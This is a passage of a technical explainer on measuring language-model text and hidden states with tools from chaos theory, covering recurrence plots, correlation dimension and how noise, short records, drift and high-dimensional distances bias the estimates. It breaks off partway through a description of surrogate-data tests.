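In a hidden-state plot with a recurrence rate of 10 percent, the dots can't all mark repeated words unless the text is extremely repetitive. In the books that Dale and colleagues studied, only about 1 percent of word pairs were identical. Puzzle solutions are more repetitive than novels, but many of the dots must still mark pairs of different words.

In the final layer, these dots probably mark pairs of moments when the model is about to write similar things, because the network computes the next-token scores from that layer. A diagonal line then means that the model made similar predictions in the same order twice. The sentences "House 2 has the red door" and "House 3 has the blue door" could produce such a line even if the model reached the first conclusion by elimination and copied the second from a clue. Conversely, a model that does the same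 sum once in digits and once in words repeats a computation, but the final layer may show no line because the next-token predictions differ.

A model's hidden states can differ even when it repeats the same words exactly. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) studied recurrent networks that write a string a given number of times and then stop. The networks write the same symbol at the same position in each copy, but their hidden states also encode how many steps remain. After the average state for each symbol was subtracted, a linear readout of two directions recovered this number on new sequences, explaining between 73 and 98 percent of the variation across five networks. A recurrence plot with a loose threshold would mark the copies as returns to the same state and miss the difference that determines when the network stops. Similarly, in Farid's repetition loops in GPT-2, the words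 stayed the same while the model became less likely to leave the loop.

To distinguish repeated text from repeated computation, a researcher could make two recurrence plots of the same trace, one from the tokens and one from the hidden states, and remove from the second every dot near a dot in the first. The remaining lines cannot come from exact repetition, but they could still come from templates. To test for that, the researcher could rewrite one of two similar passages with different words and sentence structure, feed the new text to the model by teacher forcing, and check whether the line still appears in a middle layer, where the vectors depend less directly on the next word.

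Du and Tanaka-Ishii, who define recurrence by the model's next-token probabilities, write that if the states at two moments are close, one could in theory cut the text between them without much effect on what follows. This suggests another test, in which a researcher makes the cut and lets the model continue. Suppose a trace contains the words "so the answer must be" twice, with a correction in between. The predictions at those two points may be similar enough to produce a dot on the plot, but if cutting the correction changes the final answer, the model had not returned to the same state.

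## Does the correlation dimension reveal a low-dimensional attractor in generated text?

A recurrence plot uses one distance threshold, while the correlation dimension measures how quickly the number of recurrences grows as the threshold increases. For a chaotic system with few variables, it estimates the dimension of the attractor. Researchers who applied it to language models found values far below the number of components in the vectors, and some took this as a sign of an attractor.

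### How the method works

Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia introduced the method in 1983. For a series of N points, the correlation integral C(ε) is the share of all pairs that lie less than ε apart:

C(ε) = (number of pairs closer than ε) / (N(N − 1)/2)

If C(ε) is proportional to ε^D at small distances, D is the correlation dimension. In that range, a plot of log C(ε) against log ε is a straight line with slope D.

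Suppose many points lie at random along a line of length 1. The share of pairs closer than ε is 2ε − ε², which is almost 2ε when ε is small, so halving ε halves the number of close pairs. Now put the points in a square with sides of length 1, and count a pair as close if both coordinates differ by less than ε. The share is (2ε − ε²)², or almost 4ε², so halving ε leaves only a quarter of the close pairs. The slope approaches 1 for the line and 2 for the square:

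| Change in ε | Slope for the line | Slope for the square |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| From 0.1 to 0.05 | 0.96 | 1.93 |
| From 0.01 to 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

At large thresholds the slope is too low because ε is comparable to the size of the whole set. At very small thresholds, too few pairs are close enough to count. A thousand points in the square form 499,500 pairs, but only about two of those pairs are less than 0.001 apart. Researchers therefore measure the slope between these extremes, in the scaling region, where it stays roughly constant. For the Hénon map, Grassberger and Procaccia obtained 1.21, close to the 1.26 given by another definition of dimension.

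The encyclopedia article *Grassberger-Procaccia algorithm* calls estimating the correlation dimension an ill-posed problem, because the dimension is defined in the limit ε → 0, where any finite record runs out of pairs. The choice of scaling region can also change the estimate. *Towards automated extraction and characterization of scaling regions in dynamical systems* describes a less subjective way to choose it. A program fits a line to every stretch of the curve and gives more weight to long stretches and good fits. If the resulting slopes vary widely, there is probably no scaling region.

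### Books as a series of predictions

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2024), in *Correlation Dimension of Natural Language in a Statistical Manifold*, define the state of a text at each step as the probabilities of everything that could follow. Nobody can compute this in full, so they used the model's probabilities for the next token. They measured the distance between two such distributions, p and q, with the Fisher–Rao distance:

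d(p, q) = 2 arccos(Σ √(p(w) q(w))), summed over all tokens w

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and π if they have no possible token in common. For a choice between two tokens, the distance between probabilities of (0.73, 0.27) and (0.88, 0.12) is 0.39.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii proved that two full states are always at least as far apart as their next-token distributions. Ignoring later tokens can only make states look closer together, so the measured dimension is a lower bound on the full state's dimension, which could be much higher.

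The data were 150,000 words from each of 144 books in four languages. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, processed the English books, and other GPT models processed the Chinese, Japanese and German ones. At each step, a model's input was the most recent 512 tokens. The models did not generate any text, so the series follow text that people wrote.

They also left out every step at which one token had a probability of 0.5 or more. With those steps included, the slope for *Don Quixote* fell below 2 at small distances. Random probability vectors drawn independently from a Dirichlet distribution reproduced this low slope, so a low dimension can arise even when the steps are independent.

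After this filtering, *Don Quixote* had a dimension of 6.42. The averages were 6.39 for English books, 6.81 for Chinese, 7.30 for Japanese and 5.84 for German. The curve for *Don Quixote* was nearly straight while C(ε) changed by more than six orders of magnitude, which at a slope of 6.42 corresponds to only about a tenfold change in distance.

The comparison series had very different values:

| Series | Correlation dimension |
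|---|---|
| English books | 6.39 |
| English books with the words shuffled | 13.0 |
| English books read by GPT-2 XL with random weights | 80 |
| Uniformly random distributions | Over 100 |
| Growth of a network in which new nodes favour well-connected ones | 2.0 |

The value for books therefore depends on both word order and what the model has learned. It also increases with context length, from about 4 with a context of one token to about 6.5 once the context exceeds 16 tokens. With one token of context, the prediction depends only on that token, so the series can visit at most 50,257 points, one for each token in the vocabulary. A finite set has dimension zero, so the value of 4 describes how these points are spread out at the measured distances, not an attractor.

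### Similar values across models

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025) used Euclidean distance between vectors of log-probabilities, which gives rare tokens much more weight than the Fisher–Rao distance does. If an unlikely token's probability drops from one in a million to one in a billion, the Euclidean distance is 6.9, while the Fisher–Rao distance is only 0.002. For the two-token example above, the Euclidean distance is 0.83 and the Fisher–Rao distance is 0.39. Du and Tanaka-Ishii acknowledge that rare tokens can affect the dimension even though they hardly affect the model's training loss.

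Six models (GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon3, OpenLLaMA, Yi1.5 and Mamba) all gave a correlation dimension of about 7 on an encyclopedia article about Newton's philosophy. Well-trained models averaged close to 6.5 over the first 20,000 tokens of 60 articles. The dimension varied much more between individual articles. With Qwen2.5-32B, it ranged from 3.28 for an article on the prisoner's dilemma to 8.33 for one on ontological commitment. Computer programs averaged about 5.

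Mamba, a state-space model rather than a transformer, gave a similar correlation dimension for the Newton article. This suggests that the dimension depends mostly on the text and what predicting it requires, not on the architecture's dynamics. The dimension is also robust to rounding, unlike a Lyapunov exponent from a twin computation. Compressing the weights of Qwen2.5-32B to 4 bits changed an article's dimension by only 0.14 on average.

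The scaling region is narrower than in the 2024 study. By default, the fit starts where ten pairs are closer than ε and ends where C(ε) reaches 1/N. For 20,000 tokens, the upper limit is about 10,000 pairs, so C(ε) grows a thousandfold. With a slope of 6.5, ε grows by a factor of only 1000^(1/6.5) ≈ 2.9. A slight curve can look straight over such a short range, so the fit is weak evidence of a fractal with the same structure at many scales.

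The dimension also changed during training, although the test articles stayed the same. In the Pythia models, it first fell quickly as the models learned which words tend to follow each other, then rose as they began to use longer contexts, and finally declined slowly. Perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, fell throughout training. In the two smallest models, with 14 and 160 million parameters, the dimension jumped to about 8 near the end of training, and at the same time the models became worse at repeating a sequence of symbols from their context. The dimension can therefore reveal changes in a model that don't show up in its average prediction error.

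### Repetition and hallucination

Du and Tanaka-Ishii also measured texts that repeat a short pattern such as "ab" or "012". Their average dimension was 1.83, well below that of normal text. A series that repeats exactly visits only a few points, so its dimension should be zero. A slope near 2 means that the model's predictions keep shifting as the repetitions accumulate, which Du and Tanaka-Ishii compare to a random walk. They also had to exclude distances below 10, where rounding errors dominated, so even for such simple texts the slope does not give the dimension of an attractor.

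The correlation dimension seems to depend on more than repeated words. When Du and Tanaka-Ishii rewrote ten Japanese books entirely in phonetic characters, the share of repeated token pairs rose from 0.60 to 0.78, but the average dimension rose only from 6.44 to 6.57.

Another test compared four kinds of answers to 20 general questions. GPT-4o wrote the normal, bland and incoherent answers, and the repetitive ones repeated the first sentence of a normal answer. The average dimension was 5.04 for normal answers, 4.51 for bland ones, 3.96 for incoherent ones and 3.80 for repetitive ones. A low value can therefore indicate a problem, but not which one. Incoherence can also raise the dimension, as shuffling the words of a text does.

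The evidence on hallucination comes from one article with a long list of little-known philosophers. Two Falcon3 models had dimensions of 6.68 and 8.49 on this article, and Du and Tanaka-Ishii classified them as recalling names when asked to continue the list. They classified five other models, all with dimensions below 5, as hallucinating. In the printed examples, the difference was one of degree. The better Falcon3 model gave five correct names out of nine, the other gave three out of seven, and Qwen2.5-32B, in the hallucinating group, gave two out of nine. The dimensions were also measured as the models read the real list, not as they continued it. With only seven models from two families, the result may reflect differences between the families.

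A test on generated text is more convincing. Eight models received about 512 tokens of random names and continued the list for another 512. Ranking the models by the dimension of their output gave almost the same order as a separate test of long text completion (rank correlation 0.95). Models that fall into repetition would rank low on both, so the result supports using the dimension to measure text quality, but it could occur without an attractor.

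### What happens when a model starts to loop

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, tracked the correlation dimension during generation, updating the correlation integral for the whole text so far at each new token. In one example with a Qwen3 model, the dimension stayed stable during normal writing and fell sharply when the text became repetitive. Next-token entropy had fluctuated well before then, and the share of distinct word pairs dropped only after the repetition was obvious.

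Lower temperatures led to more looping and lower dimensions. Du and Tanaka-Ishii also adjusted the temperature continually to keep next-token entropy constant. Texts still collapsed when the entropy was too low, so a gradual fall in entropy cannot be the only cause of looping.

They illustrate the process with a random two-variable system. At each step, it randomly picks one of several rules, some of which pull the point left and others right. The more time the point has spent on one side, the more likely it is to be pulled there again. At high temperature the point visits both sides, but at low temperature it gets stuck on one, and the dimension of the visited region falls. The system remains random throughout, so a drop in dimension doesn't mean the dynamics have become deterministic.

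The 2025 study described degeneration as a collapse onto a "lower-dimensional attractor". The 2026 paper is more cautious and states that attractors in systems such as language models are "generally neither well-defined nor directly observable". It treats the dimension as a measure of how much of the state space a text still explores. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) likewise uses dimension as one diagnostic among several, and warns that an apparently stable cluster of states may be an artifact of sampling or the prompt's format.

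### First and last layers

Jaca and colleagues applied the method to hidden states from the first and last layers of their 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and compared them with a set of random vectors. Apart from repeated tokens, the first-layer states looked like the random vectors. In 1,536 dimensions, the distances between independent random vectors typically differ by only about 2 percent, so C(ε) has a steep slope, rising from almost 0 to almost 1 over a very narrow range of ε.

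The last-layer states had a gentler slope, which Jaca and colleagues consider consistent with low-dimensional deterministic chaos. They give no numerical dimension in the text. They note that the value depends on the choice of distance, so they treat it as a sign of deterministic structure rather than the exact dimension of an attractor.

Even this weaker reading isn't justified, because they also found a low dimension in something with no dynamics, the model's fixed table of roughly 150,000 token embeddings. Its correlation dimension was much lower than that of random vectors. Training places the vectors of related tokens near each other, which can reduce the dimension whether or not a deterministic process moves between them.

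Sampling at temperature 0.6 disrupted the scaling in the last layer but hardly affected the first. Jaca and colleagues conclude that randomness suppresses the chaotic dynamics. A simpler explanation is that sampling changes the text. In some of their runs, greedy decoding produced numbered lists and repeated templates, which create many close pairs of hidden states. If sampled text produces fewer such pairs, the curve would change even without chaos. Studies of human-written text are also evidence against their explanation. Du and Tanaka-Ishii found nearly straight curves for such text without greedy decoding, although they used predictions instead of hidden states.

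A useful control would run the model over human-written text on the same topics, using teacher forcing. If the last-layer states scaled in the same way, the scaling could not be evidence that the model's own generation is deterministic.

### Coloured noise

In 1989, a purely random process with a finite correlation dimension cast doubt on many claims of low-dimensional chaos. Osborne and Provenzale (1989), in *Finite correlation dimension for stochastic systems with power-law spectra*, studied coloured noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. Its power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^α. They built the series by adding waves with these strengths and random starting positions. For α between 1 and 3, the estimated dimension was

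D = 2/(α − 1)

A random walk has α = 2, which gives D = 2. A D of 6.5, like that of natural language, requires α ≈ 1.31.

Theiler (1991), in *Some comments on the correlation dimension of 1/f^α noise*, explains where the finite value comes from. Suppose the typical distance travelled in T steps grows as T^H. For a random walk, H = 1/2, so the walk covers a distance r in about r² steps. If it rarely returns to where it has been, almost all the points within r of a given point came just before or after it. Their number grows as r², so the estimated dimension is 2. In general the estimate is 1/H, so it measures how rough the path is rather than how many variables drive the system.

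In an appendix to their 2024 study, Du and Tanaka-Ishii compare the correlation dimension of 6.5 to that of fractional Brownian motion with H = 0.15, which is 1/0.15 ≈ 6.7. Fractional Brownian motion is a random process that generalizes the random walk, and it has no attractor.

A longer series doesn't always reveal whether a finite dimension comes from an attractor or from noise. In the 2024 study, the average dimension of the English books settled near 6.5 as the text length increased to 150,000 words. This makes the measurement more reliable, but the estimate for ideal coloured noise also stays finite however long the series is.

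Theiler recommends leaving out pairs of points that are closer in time than the series' correlation time. For coloured noise, the correlation time is as long as the record, so no pairs remain and the method gives no false dimension. The formulas in the 2024 and 2025 studies include all pairs. The slope of about 6.5 may persist for language without the nearby pairs, since next-token predictions change abruptly from one word to the next and the 2025 study found similar predictions whole sentences apart. If it did, a crinkled path would be an unlikely explanation for the slope. The series would be returning to similar predictions, but it could still be random.

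*Distinguishing between low-dimensional dynamics and randomness in measured time series* (Provenzale, Smith and colleagues, 1992) gives another example that resembles text with changing topics. Its series consists of independent random numbers between −1 and 1, with added jumps of about 10, up and then down, roughly every 100 steps. The estimated dimension was 2.7 with delay vectors of up to eight values. Hidden states that fluctuate within one topic and then jump to another could produce a finite slope in the same way.

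### Finite slope, low-dimensional set, deterministic attractor

A finite slope describes only the distances between points in one record. The claim that a system stays on a low-dimensional set is stronger, because it requires later points to fall on the same set. A deterministic attractor also requires a rule that determines how the system moves on the set and brings nearby trajectories toward it.

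| Example | Finite slope? | Returns to a fixed low-dimensional set? | Deterministic rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured noise with α = 1.31 | Yes, about 6.5 | No | No |
| Independent random points on a circle | Yes, 1 | Yes | No |
| Hénon map | Yes, about 1.2 | Yes | Yes |

The correlation integral uses the distances between points but ignores their order, so it cannot distinguish random points on a circle from a point that moves around it by a fixed angle at each step, provided both cover the circle evenly. Delay vectors restore some of the order, but in the 2025 study adding them hardly changed the slope at small distances.

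The language studies support a finite slope over a narrow range of distances. They don't show that the full state stays on a low-dimensional set, because the values are lower bounds computed from predictions or single hidden states. They also provide no evidence of a deterministic attractor with a dimension of 6 or 7.

Jones had much stronger evidence of an attractor in the soft-token loop. At one setting, 298,800 states from 498 separate trajectories formed the same layered filaments. At another, the loop was chaotic but its text repeated every seven tokens. Jones plotted the probability of one token against its value one cycle later, and the points fell on a single curve with one hump. When Jones used this curve as a rule for the next value, its Lyapunov exponent was 0.647 per cycle, compared with 0.636 for the full loop. The one-variable rule therefore closely matched the rate at which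 small differences grew in the 896-variable loop. No study has found such a rule for ordinary generated text.

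## How do noise, short records and drift distort the measurements?

Jones could run the soft-token loop in 64-bit arithmetic for as long as the analysis required. Ordinary generation usually rounds more coarsely and often samples tokens at random. It ends after a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and the character of the text changes along the way. Each of these differences can create or hide the patterns that the tools detect.

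### Dynamical and observational noise

García and colleagues write a noisy system as two equations:

x(t) = f(x(t − 1)) + ε(t)

y(t) = h(x(t)) + γ(t)

Here x is the state, y is the recorded value, ε is dynamical noise and γ is observational noise. Dynamical noise enters the state and so affects everything that follows, while observational noise changes only the record. In the logistic map, an error of 0.001 in the state grows to the size of the whole interval in about ten steps, but the same error in a single reading has no effect on later readings.

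| Source of error | Kind | Can averaging remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling a token | Dynamical | No |
| Rounding during generation | Dynamical if it changes a token | No |
| Rounding in a teacher-forced pass | Observational | Largely, if the error varies between passes |
| Saving the vectors with fewer bits | Observational | No, the error repeats exactly |
| Compressing the model's weights | Neither, since it changes the rule f | No |
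| Random projection of the vectors | Observational | Yes, over several projections |

Averaging 100 readings with independent errors makes the error ten times smaller. But repeating a pass on the same hardware normally produces the same rounding errors, so a researcher has to vary something harmless, such as the batch layout, to make the errors differ. Islam and colleagues added tiny random disturbances for this purpose.

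Averaging over sampled runs doesn't work because the runs contain different texts. If half continue with "yes" and half with "no", the average hidden state describes neither continuation. Replaying saved random draws or holding the text fixed with teacher forcing works better.

Quantisation means storing numbers with fewer bits, and its effect depends on which numbers are stored this way. Quantising the weights produces a slightly different model, so a longer record measures that model more precisely but doesn't remove the difference from the original. If the software quantises the vectors it keeps for earlier tokens, the error carries into later computations and can change the text, so it counts as dynamical noise.

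A random projection shortens every hidden state, for example from 4,096 components to 100, by multiplying it by the same matrix of random numbers. Eftekhari and colleagues cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that random projections can approximately preserve the distances within a finite set of points. With k components, the typical error in a distance is about 1/√(2k), or 7 percent for 100 components and 2 percent for 1,000. Recording more tokens does not reduce this error, but averaging the squared distances from ten independent projections to 100 components does, because it is equivalent to one projection to 1,000.

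Observational noise alone can make trajectories appear to diverge. Suppose the true state never changes and each reading has a random error of about 1. With many readings, a given reading's nearest neighbour may be only 0.1 away. One step later, both readings have new errors and the typical gap is about 1, so the distance seems to have grown tenfold and its natural logarithm by 2.3. Wolf's algorithm keeps choosing new neighbours, so it would count this jump each time and give a large positive exponent for a system at rest.

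### How delay vectors amplify noise

The sensitivity of delay vectors to noise is easy to see when an unrecorded quantity v only weakly affects the recorded quantity u:

u(t + 1) = 0.5 u(t) + 0.01 v(t)

Two exact readings of u determine v, since v(t) = 100 u(t + 1) − 50 u(t). But if the readings have independent errors of 0.001, the error in v is about 0.11.

In 1991, Martin Casdagli and colleagues defined noise amplification by comparing the prediction error of an ideal model with the size of a small observational error. Their scaling laws show that when an attractor's dimension and Lyapunov exponents are both large, the amplification becomes extremely large however the researcher builds the state space, so the series is random for practical purposes even if its rule is deterministic.

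This is roughly because a state with many unknowns needs many readings, and with one reading per step, some of them must be old. Chaos makes old readings less useful for estimating the current state. If gaps between nearby states double at each step, an error in a reading from ten steps ago becomes an error about a thousand times larger in the current state.

The choice of delays still matters when the amplification is moderate. Uzal, Grinblat and Verdes (2012), in *Optimal reconstruction of dynamical systems*, propose choosing the reconstruction that minimises a measure of noise amplification. Their measure can compare delay vectors with other coordinates, such as principal components. For a language model, recording many components at each step also limits the amplification, because the researcher doesn't have to rely on old values of a single channel.

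### How temperature changes the readings

Farid compared GPT-2 with a Duffing oscillator, in this case a mass on a spring with two resting positions, shaken by a periodic force. Noise in the oscillator is dynamical, like sampling in the model. Farid measured determinism, which is calculated from recurrence plots, and spectral entropy, which is 0 for a single frequency and 1 for white noise. The values are medians over ten noise sequences and ten prompts.

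| System | Setting | Determinism | Spectral entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | No noise | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Oscillator | Moderate noise | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Oscillator | Strong noise | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | T = 0.3, often looping | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| GPT-2 | T = 0.9, coherent | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 | T = 1.6, incoherent | 0.17 | 0.95 |

Determinism falls in both systems as the noise increases. Spectral entropy separates loops from other text but not coherent text from incoherent text.

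The oscillator comparison shows how noise breaks up a periodic signal. Noise and chaos both give a broad spectrum, and the comparison doesn't help to tell them apart because none of the oscillator's three settings is noise-free chaos. In GPT-2, temperature also changes which words the model writes, so the fall in determinism reflects both noise and less repetitive text.

### How long does a record have to be?

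A record of N points contains about N²/2 pairs. On an attractor of dimension D, roughly one pair in 10^D is closer than a tenth of the attractor's size. To find such pairs at all, N² must be at least about 10^D, which gives

D ≤ 2 log₁₀ N

Eckmann and Ruelle (1992) introduced this limit in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*. Estimating an exponent from a record is harder than estimating a dimension, because each chosen point needs close neighbours, whereas a dimension estimate can use close pairs from anywhere in the record. One point has about N/10^D neighbours within a tenth of the attractor's size, so the limit on D becomes log₁₀ N. *Detecting chaos in a complex system* (2013) gives the same difference as a factor of 2 in the formula for the dimension and 1 in the formula for exponents. Estimating exponents therefore requires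 the square of the number of points needed to estimate the dimension of the same attractor.

For permutation entropy, the minimum record length depends on the number of possible patterns (m!). A common rule of thumb is to have at least five windows per pattern.

| Tokens | Largest measurable dimension | Largest dimension for exponents | Highest order for permutation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 4 |
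| 1,000 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 4,000 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 6 |
| 32,000 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 7 |

If the order is too high for the length of the record, the estimated entropy is too low. With order 6 and 256 tokens, the 251 windows cannot cover all 720 patterns, so even random numbers give a normalized entropy of at most ln 251 / ln 720 ≈ 0.84. When windows clearly outnumber patterns, the typical shortfall for order m is about (m! − 1) divided by twice the number of windows. For order 4 and 256 tokens, this is 0.045 nats, or 1.4 percent of the maximum.

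The limits for the dimension are generous, since a few close pairs are too few to form a straight line. *The prediction of future from the past* (2012) reports Leonard Smith's much stricter proposal, which requires about 42^D points for a dimension of D. For a dimension of 6.5, Eckmann and Ruelle's formula gives about 1,800 points and Smith's about 36 billion. The requirement also depends on the attractor. According to *Estimating the Fractal Dimension, K_2-entropy, and the Predictability of the Atmosphere*, 2,000 points were enough to give a satisfactory estimate for the Hénon map with eight-dimensional delay vectors.

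A program will return a dimension above the limit if it measures the slope over a narrower range of distances. With 150,000 words the limit is 10.4, but Du and Tanaka-Ishii obtained 80 for English books processed by GPT-2 XL with random weights. Measuring that slope over a tenfold range of distances would require about 10⁴⁰ words. The curve was steep, but that cannot establish that an 80-dimensional fractal set exists.

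More often, a short record makes the dimension look too small. *Estimating the Fractal Dimension* warns that the scaling region can look convincing even when the series is too short, and that adding interpolated points produces another false slope. *The prediction of future from the past* says many researchers overlooked this limit in the 1980s, which led to misleading papers even in important journals. *Estimating fractal dimensions* (Datseris, Kottlarz and colleagues, 2021) recounts one disputed claim, that the whole climate system has a dimension of about 3.

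Datseris and colleagues also tested whether newer estimators are more reliable. The correlation method was the most accurate on noiseless simulated data, but on real measurements it was more affected by noise than a method based on extreme values, which infers the dimension from how often a trajectory comes unusually close to a given point. However, the extreme-value method also found low dimensions in stock-market prices that four different checks rated as "significant". A low dimension estimated from a language model's hidden states would likewise need support from evidence other than the estimate itself.

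Traditional delay methods soon require an impossible number of samples to estimate Lyapunov exponents. *Reconstruction, forecasting, and stability of chaotic dynamics from partial data* (2023) estimates that they would need at least 10¹⁴ samples to find just the largest exponent of Lorenz-96, a simplified weather model, with 20 variables. With recurrent networks trained to imitate the system, about 10⁵ samples were enough. In a language model, researchers can avoid the problem by perturbing the network directly.

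With too few points, the estimated exponent tends to be too low. If the distance to the nearest neighbour is half the size of the attractor, it can at most roughly double before it stops growing. The review *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) calls dimension estimates "quite robust" but exponent estimates "unstable", because they are often extremely sensitive to the algorithm's settings, noise and record length.

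Bootstrapping, the usual way to attach error bars, can also fail. It recalculates a result from many random samples of the data. Ziehmann et al. (1999) showed that this gives inappropriate confidence bounds for the exponents of deterministic chaos. An exponent depends on the order in which the Jacobians are multiplied, and resampling scrambles that order.

Combining many answers gives more points than a single answer. Estimates of the correlation dimension can include pairs of points from different answers, provided the answers cover the same set of states. If the answers come from different prompts, the estimate may instead measure how the prompts differ. Repeating one prompt under greedy decoding adds no new points, because the runs should be identical.

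### Drift within one text

A generating model is what Tan and colleagues call an autonomous system, because its rule stays the same over time. The statistics of its hidden states can still change along the text, for at least three reasons:

- **Content:** an answer may restate the problem, work through it and then present a conclusion.
- **Context length:** attention draws on more and more tokens. If it weighted them equally, one token would contribute 1 percent of the average in a context of 100 tokens and 0.1 percent in a context of 1,000.
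- **Position:** models use information about where each token stands, so the same phrase can have different hidden states early and late in a text.

A longer recording may not solve this. Farid notes that the usual results on stationary distributions don't directly apply, because the space of contexts grows with each token. The averages may keep changing as the text gets longer.

Drift affects some measurements much more than others. Suppose one component fluctuates randomly by about 1 at each step while its average rises by 0.01 per token. The chance that the next value is higher than the current one rises only from 50 to 50.3 percent, so order-3 permutation entropy hardly changes. Recurrences, counted here as pairs of readings less than 1 apart, change much more. Without the trend, 52 percent of pairs would be that close. For readings 500 tokens apart, the trend adds a gap of 5, and the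 share falls to 0.2 percent.

A recurrence plot of a drifting series has few dots far from the main diagonal. If the researcher fixes the recurrence rate, more dots fall near the diagonal, where they form longer lines and raise determinism. Drift also affects the correlation dimension, because most of the neighbouring points it leaves are close in time. These pairs can give the correlation sum a finite slope without an attractor, as coloured noise does.

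**Shorter windows.** A shorter window contains less drift but also fewer points. In the example, a window of 1,000 tokens contains a drift of 10, ten times the size of the fluctuations. A window of 50 contains a drift of only 0.5, but the largest measurable dimension is then 3.4, and there is enough data only for order-3 patterns. Halving the window halves the drift and lowers the dimension limit by 0.6. No window length suits every tool, so a result should hold over a range of lengths.

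Analysing the differences between successive values removes a steady trend but amplifies observational noise. If each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the error is 1.4 for a first difference and 2.4 for a second. Another method adds less noise when removing positional drift: run the model on many unrelated texts, average the hidden states at each position and subtract that average. This doesn't remove the effects of changing content. To control for those, a researcher could compare only matching phases from many answers, such as the first 200 tokens after each model has restated the problem. That also provides more data without longer windows.

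### Distances between vectors with thousands of components

Distances become less informative as the number of independent components grows. For random vectors with k independent components of equal spread, distances typically differ from their average by a fraction 1/√(2k), or 1.1 percent for 4,096 components. Among 1,000 such vectors, a given vector's nearest neighbour is about 96 percent of the average distance away, and its farthest about 104 percent. A threshold at the 10th percentile of the distances would count a tenth of the pairs as recurrences, although they are hardly closer than the rest.

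Hidden states are less uniform than this. Carson and Reisizadeh found about half of the variance in only 40 directions, so nearby and distant states should differ more clearly. But noise can still make distances similar, because it can spread over all components. Suppose the meaningful changes lie in six directions, each with a spread of 1, and every one of the 4,096 components has an independent error of 0.1. Two identical states then appear about 9.1 apart, and two unrelated ones about 9.7. After projection onto the six directions, identical states appear about 0.35 apart and unrelated ones about 3.5. A random projection doesn't help, since it keeps signal and noise in the same proportion.

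**Outlier channels.** A few components can also dominate the distance. Mingjie Sun and colleagues, cited by Farid, found activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest and nearly independent of the input. If one component has a spread of 100 and the other 4,095 have a spread of 1, that component accounts for 71 percent of the average squared distance. The distances then mostly reflect one channel, and the correlation dimension can be close to 1 over a wide range.

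A large constant component cancels out of Euclidean distances, but it makes cosine distances misleadingly small unless the researcher first subtracts the average vector.

For the recurrence plots of GPT-2, Farid scaled each vector to length 1, standardised every component and left out the first 64 tokens. Standardising stops large components from dominating, but it can also magnify nearly constant ones whose small changes are mostly rounding error. It makes sense to exclude those. Farid also fixed the recurrence rate at 5 percent. With a fixed rate, a histogram of the distances can show whether the marked pairs are unusually close.

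Cosine distance ignores the length of the final vector, which is an advantage because many models rescale that vector by its length before computing the token scores, so the length has almost no influence on the next token. But for a small angle θ in radians, cosine distance is about θ²/2, which distorts both correlation dimensions and Lyapunov exponents. The estimated correlation dimension is halved, so a set with dimension 6 when measured by angle appears to have dimension 3. Lyapunov exponents double, because a gap that doubles in angle becomes four times larger in cosine distance. Using the angle itself avoids both errors.

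A repeated token has the same token embedding each time, so some distances in a series of embeddings are zero. If 1 percent of pairs match exactly, the correlation integral never falls below 0.01, however small the threshold. This flattens the log-log slope used to estimate the dimension. For a set with a true dimension of 6, the slope has already dropped to 3 at the distance where the non-identical pairs also contribute 1 percent. Wolf's algorithm fails on zero distances because it would have to divide by them. In deeper layers, context makes the vectors differ, but repeated phrases can still create a cluster of very small distances. A researcher can exclude pairs with the same recent tokens and check how much the result changes.

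### Direction of the errors by tool

Each problem below is listed with the direction in which it most often distorts the measurements. When a record has several problems, their effects can partly cancel. "Close in time" means within the Theiler window.

| Tool | Noise | Short record | Drift | High-dimensional distances | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay embedding | Dimension m too high | m too low | m too low if neighbours are only close in time | m too low, since few neighbours look false | Choose delays by noise amplification; exclude neighbours close in time |
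| Permutation entropy | Too high | Too low | Little effect, or too low if the trend is steep | No effect on a single channel | Lower the order; combine matching phases of many answers |
| Lyapunov exponents from a record | Too high | Too low | Either direction | Too low; doubled by cosine distance | Perturb the network directly; vary the starting gap |
| Determinism in recurrence plots | Too low | Either direction, as edges cut lines short | Too high at a fixed recurrence rate | Too high with repeated tokens | Exclude pairs close in time; standardise components; inspect the distances |
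| Correlation dimension | Too high at small distances | Too low | Usually too low | Too low with repeated tokens or a dominant channel; halved by cosine distance | Exclude matching tokens and pairs close in time; use angles; check the length limit |

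## What would count as validating such a readout?

Brain researchers have already used these tools to make claims that were later corrected. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages at the scalp. *Nonlinear dynamical analysis of EEG and MEG* (2005) describes one approach, which was to reconstruct an attractor from the recording and measure the attractor's dimension or Lyapunov exponents. From the mid-1980s, several groups obtained low correlation dimensions and took them as signs of low-dimensional chaos in the brain.

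Theiler and Rapp (1996), in *Re-examination of the evidence for low-dimensional, nonlinear structure in the human electroencephalogram*, reanalyzed recordings from healthy people and concluded that the low dimension found earlier probably came from oversampling. Readings were so frequent that successive points were nearly equal, and pairs that were close only in time produced a finite slope. Theiler and Rapp used a version of the algorithm less sensitive to this problem and compared the recordings with artificial series that had the same linear correlations. The recordings now looked more like filtered noise (a random series smoothed by a linear rule). The correlation dimension was also poor at distinguishing rest from mental activity. One early round of this work covered 220 signals, with 39 artificial series for each signal and six embeddings, for a total of 52,800 dimension estimates.

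Palus (1996) found a nonlinear component in EEG, but it was inconsistent with low-dimensional chaos. Ruling out linear noise therefore doesn't show that a system has an attractor.

### How a surrogate test works

James Theiler and colleagues introduced these artificial series, called surrogate data, in 1992. Tan and colleagues divide the test into six steps:

1. State a null hypothesis, which is a simple explanation of the data, such as "the values are independent random numbers".
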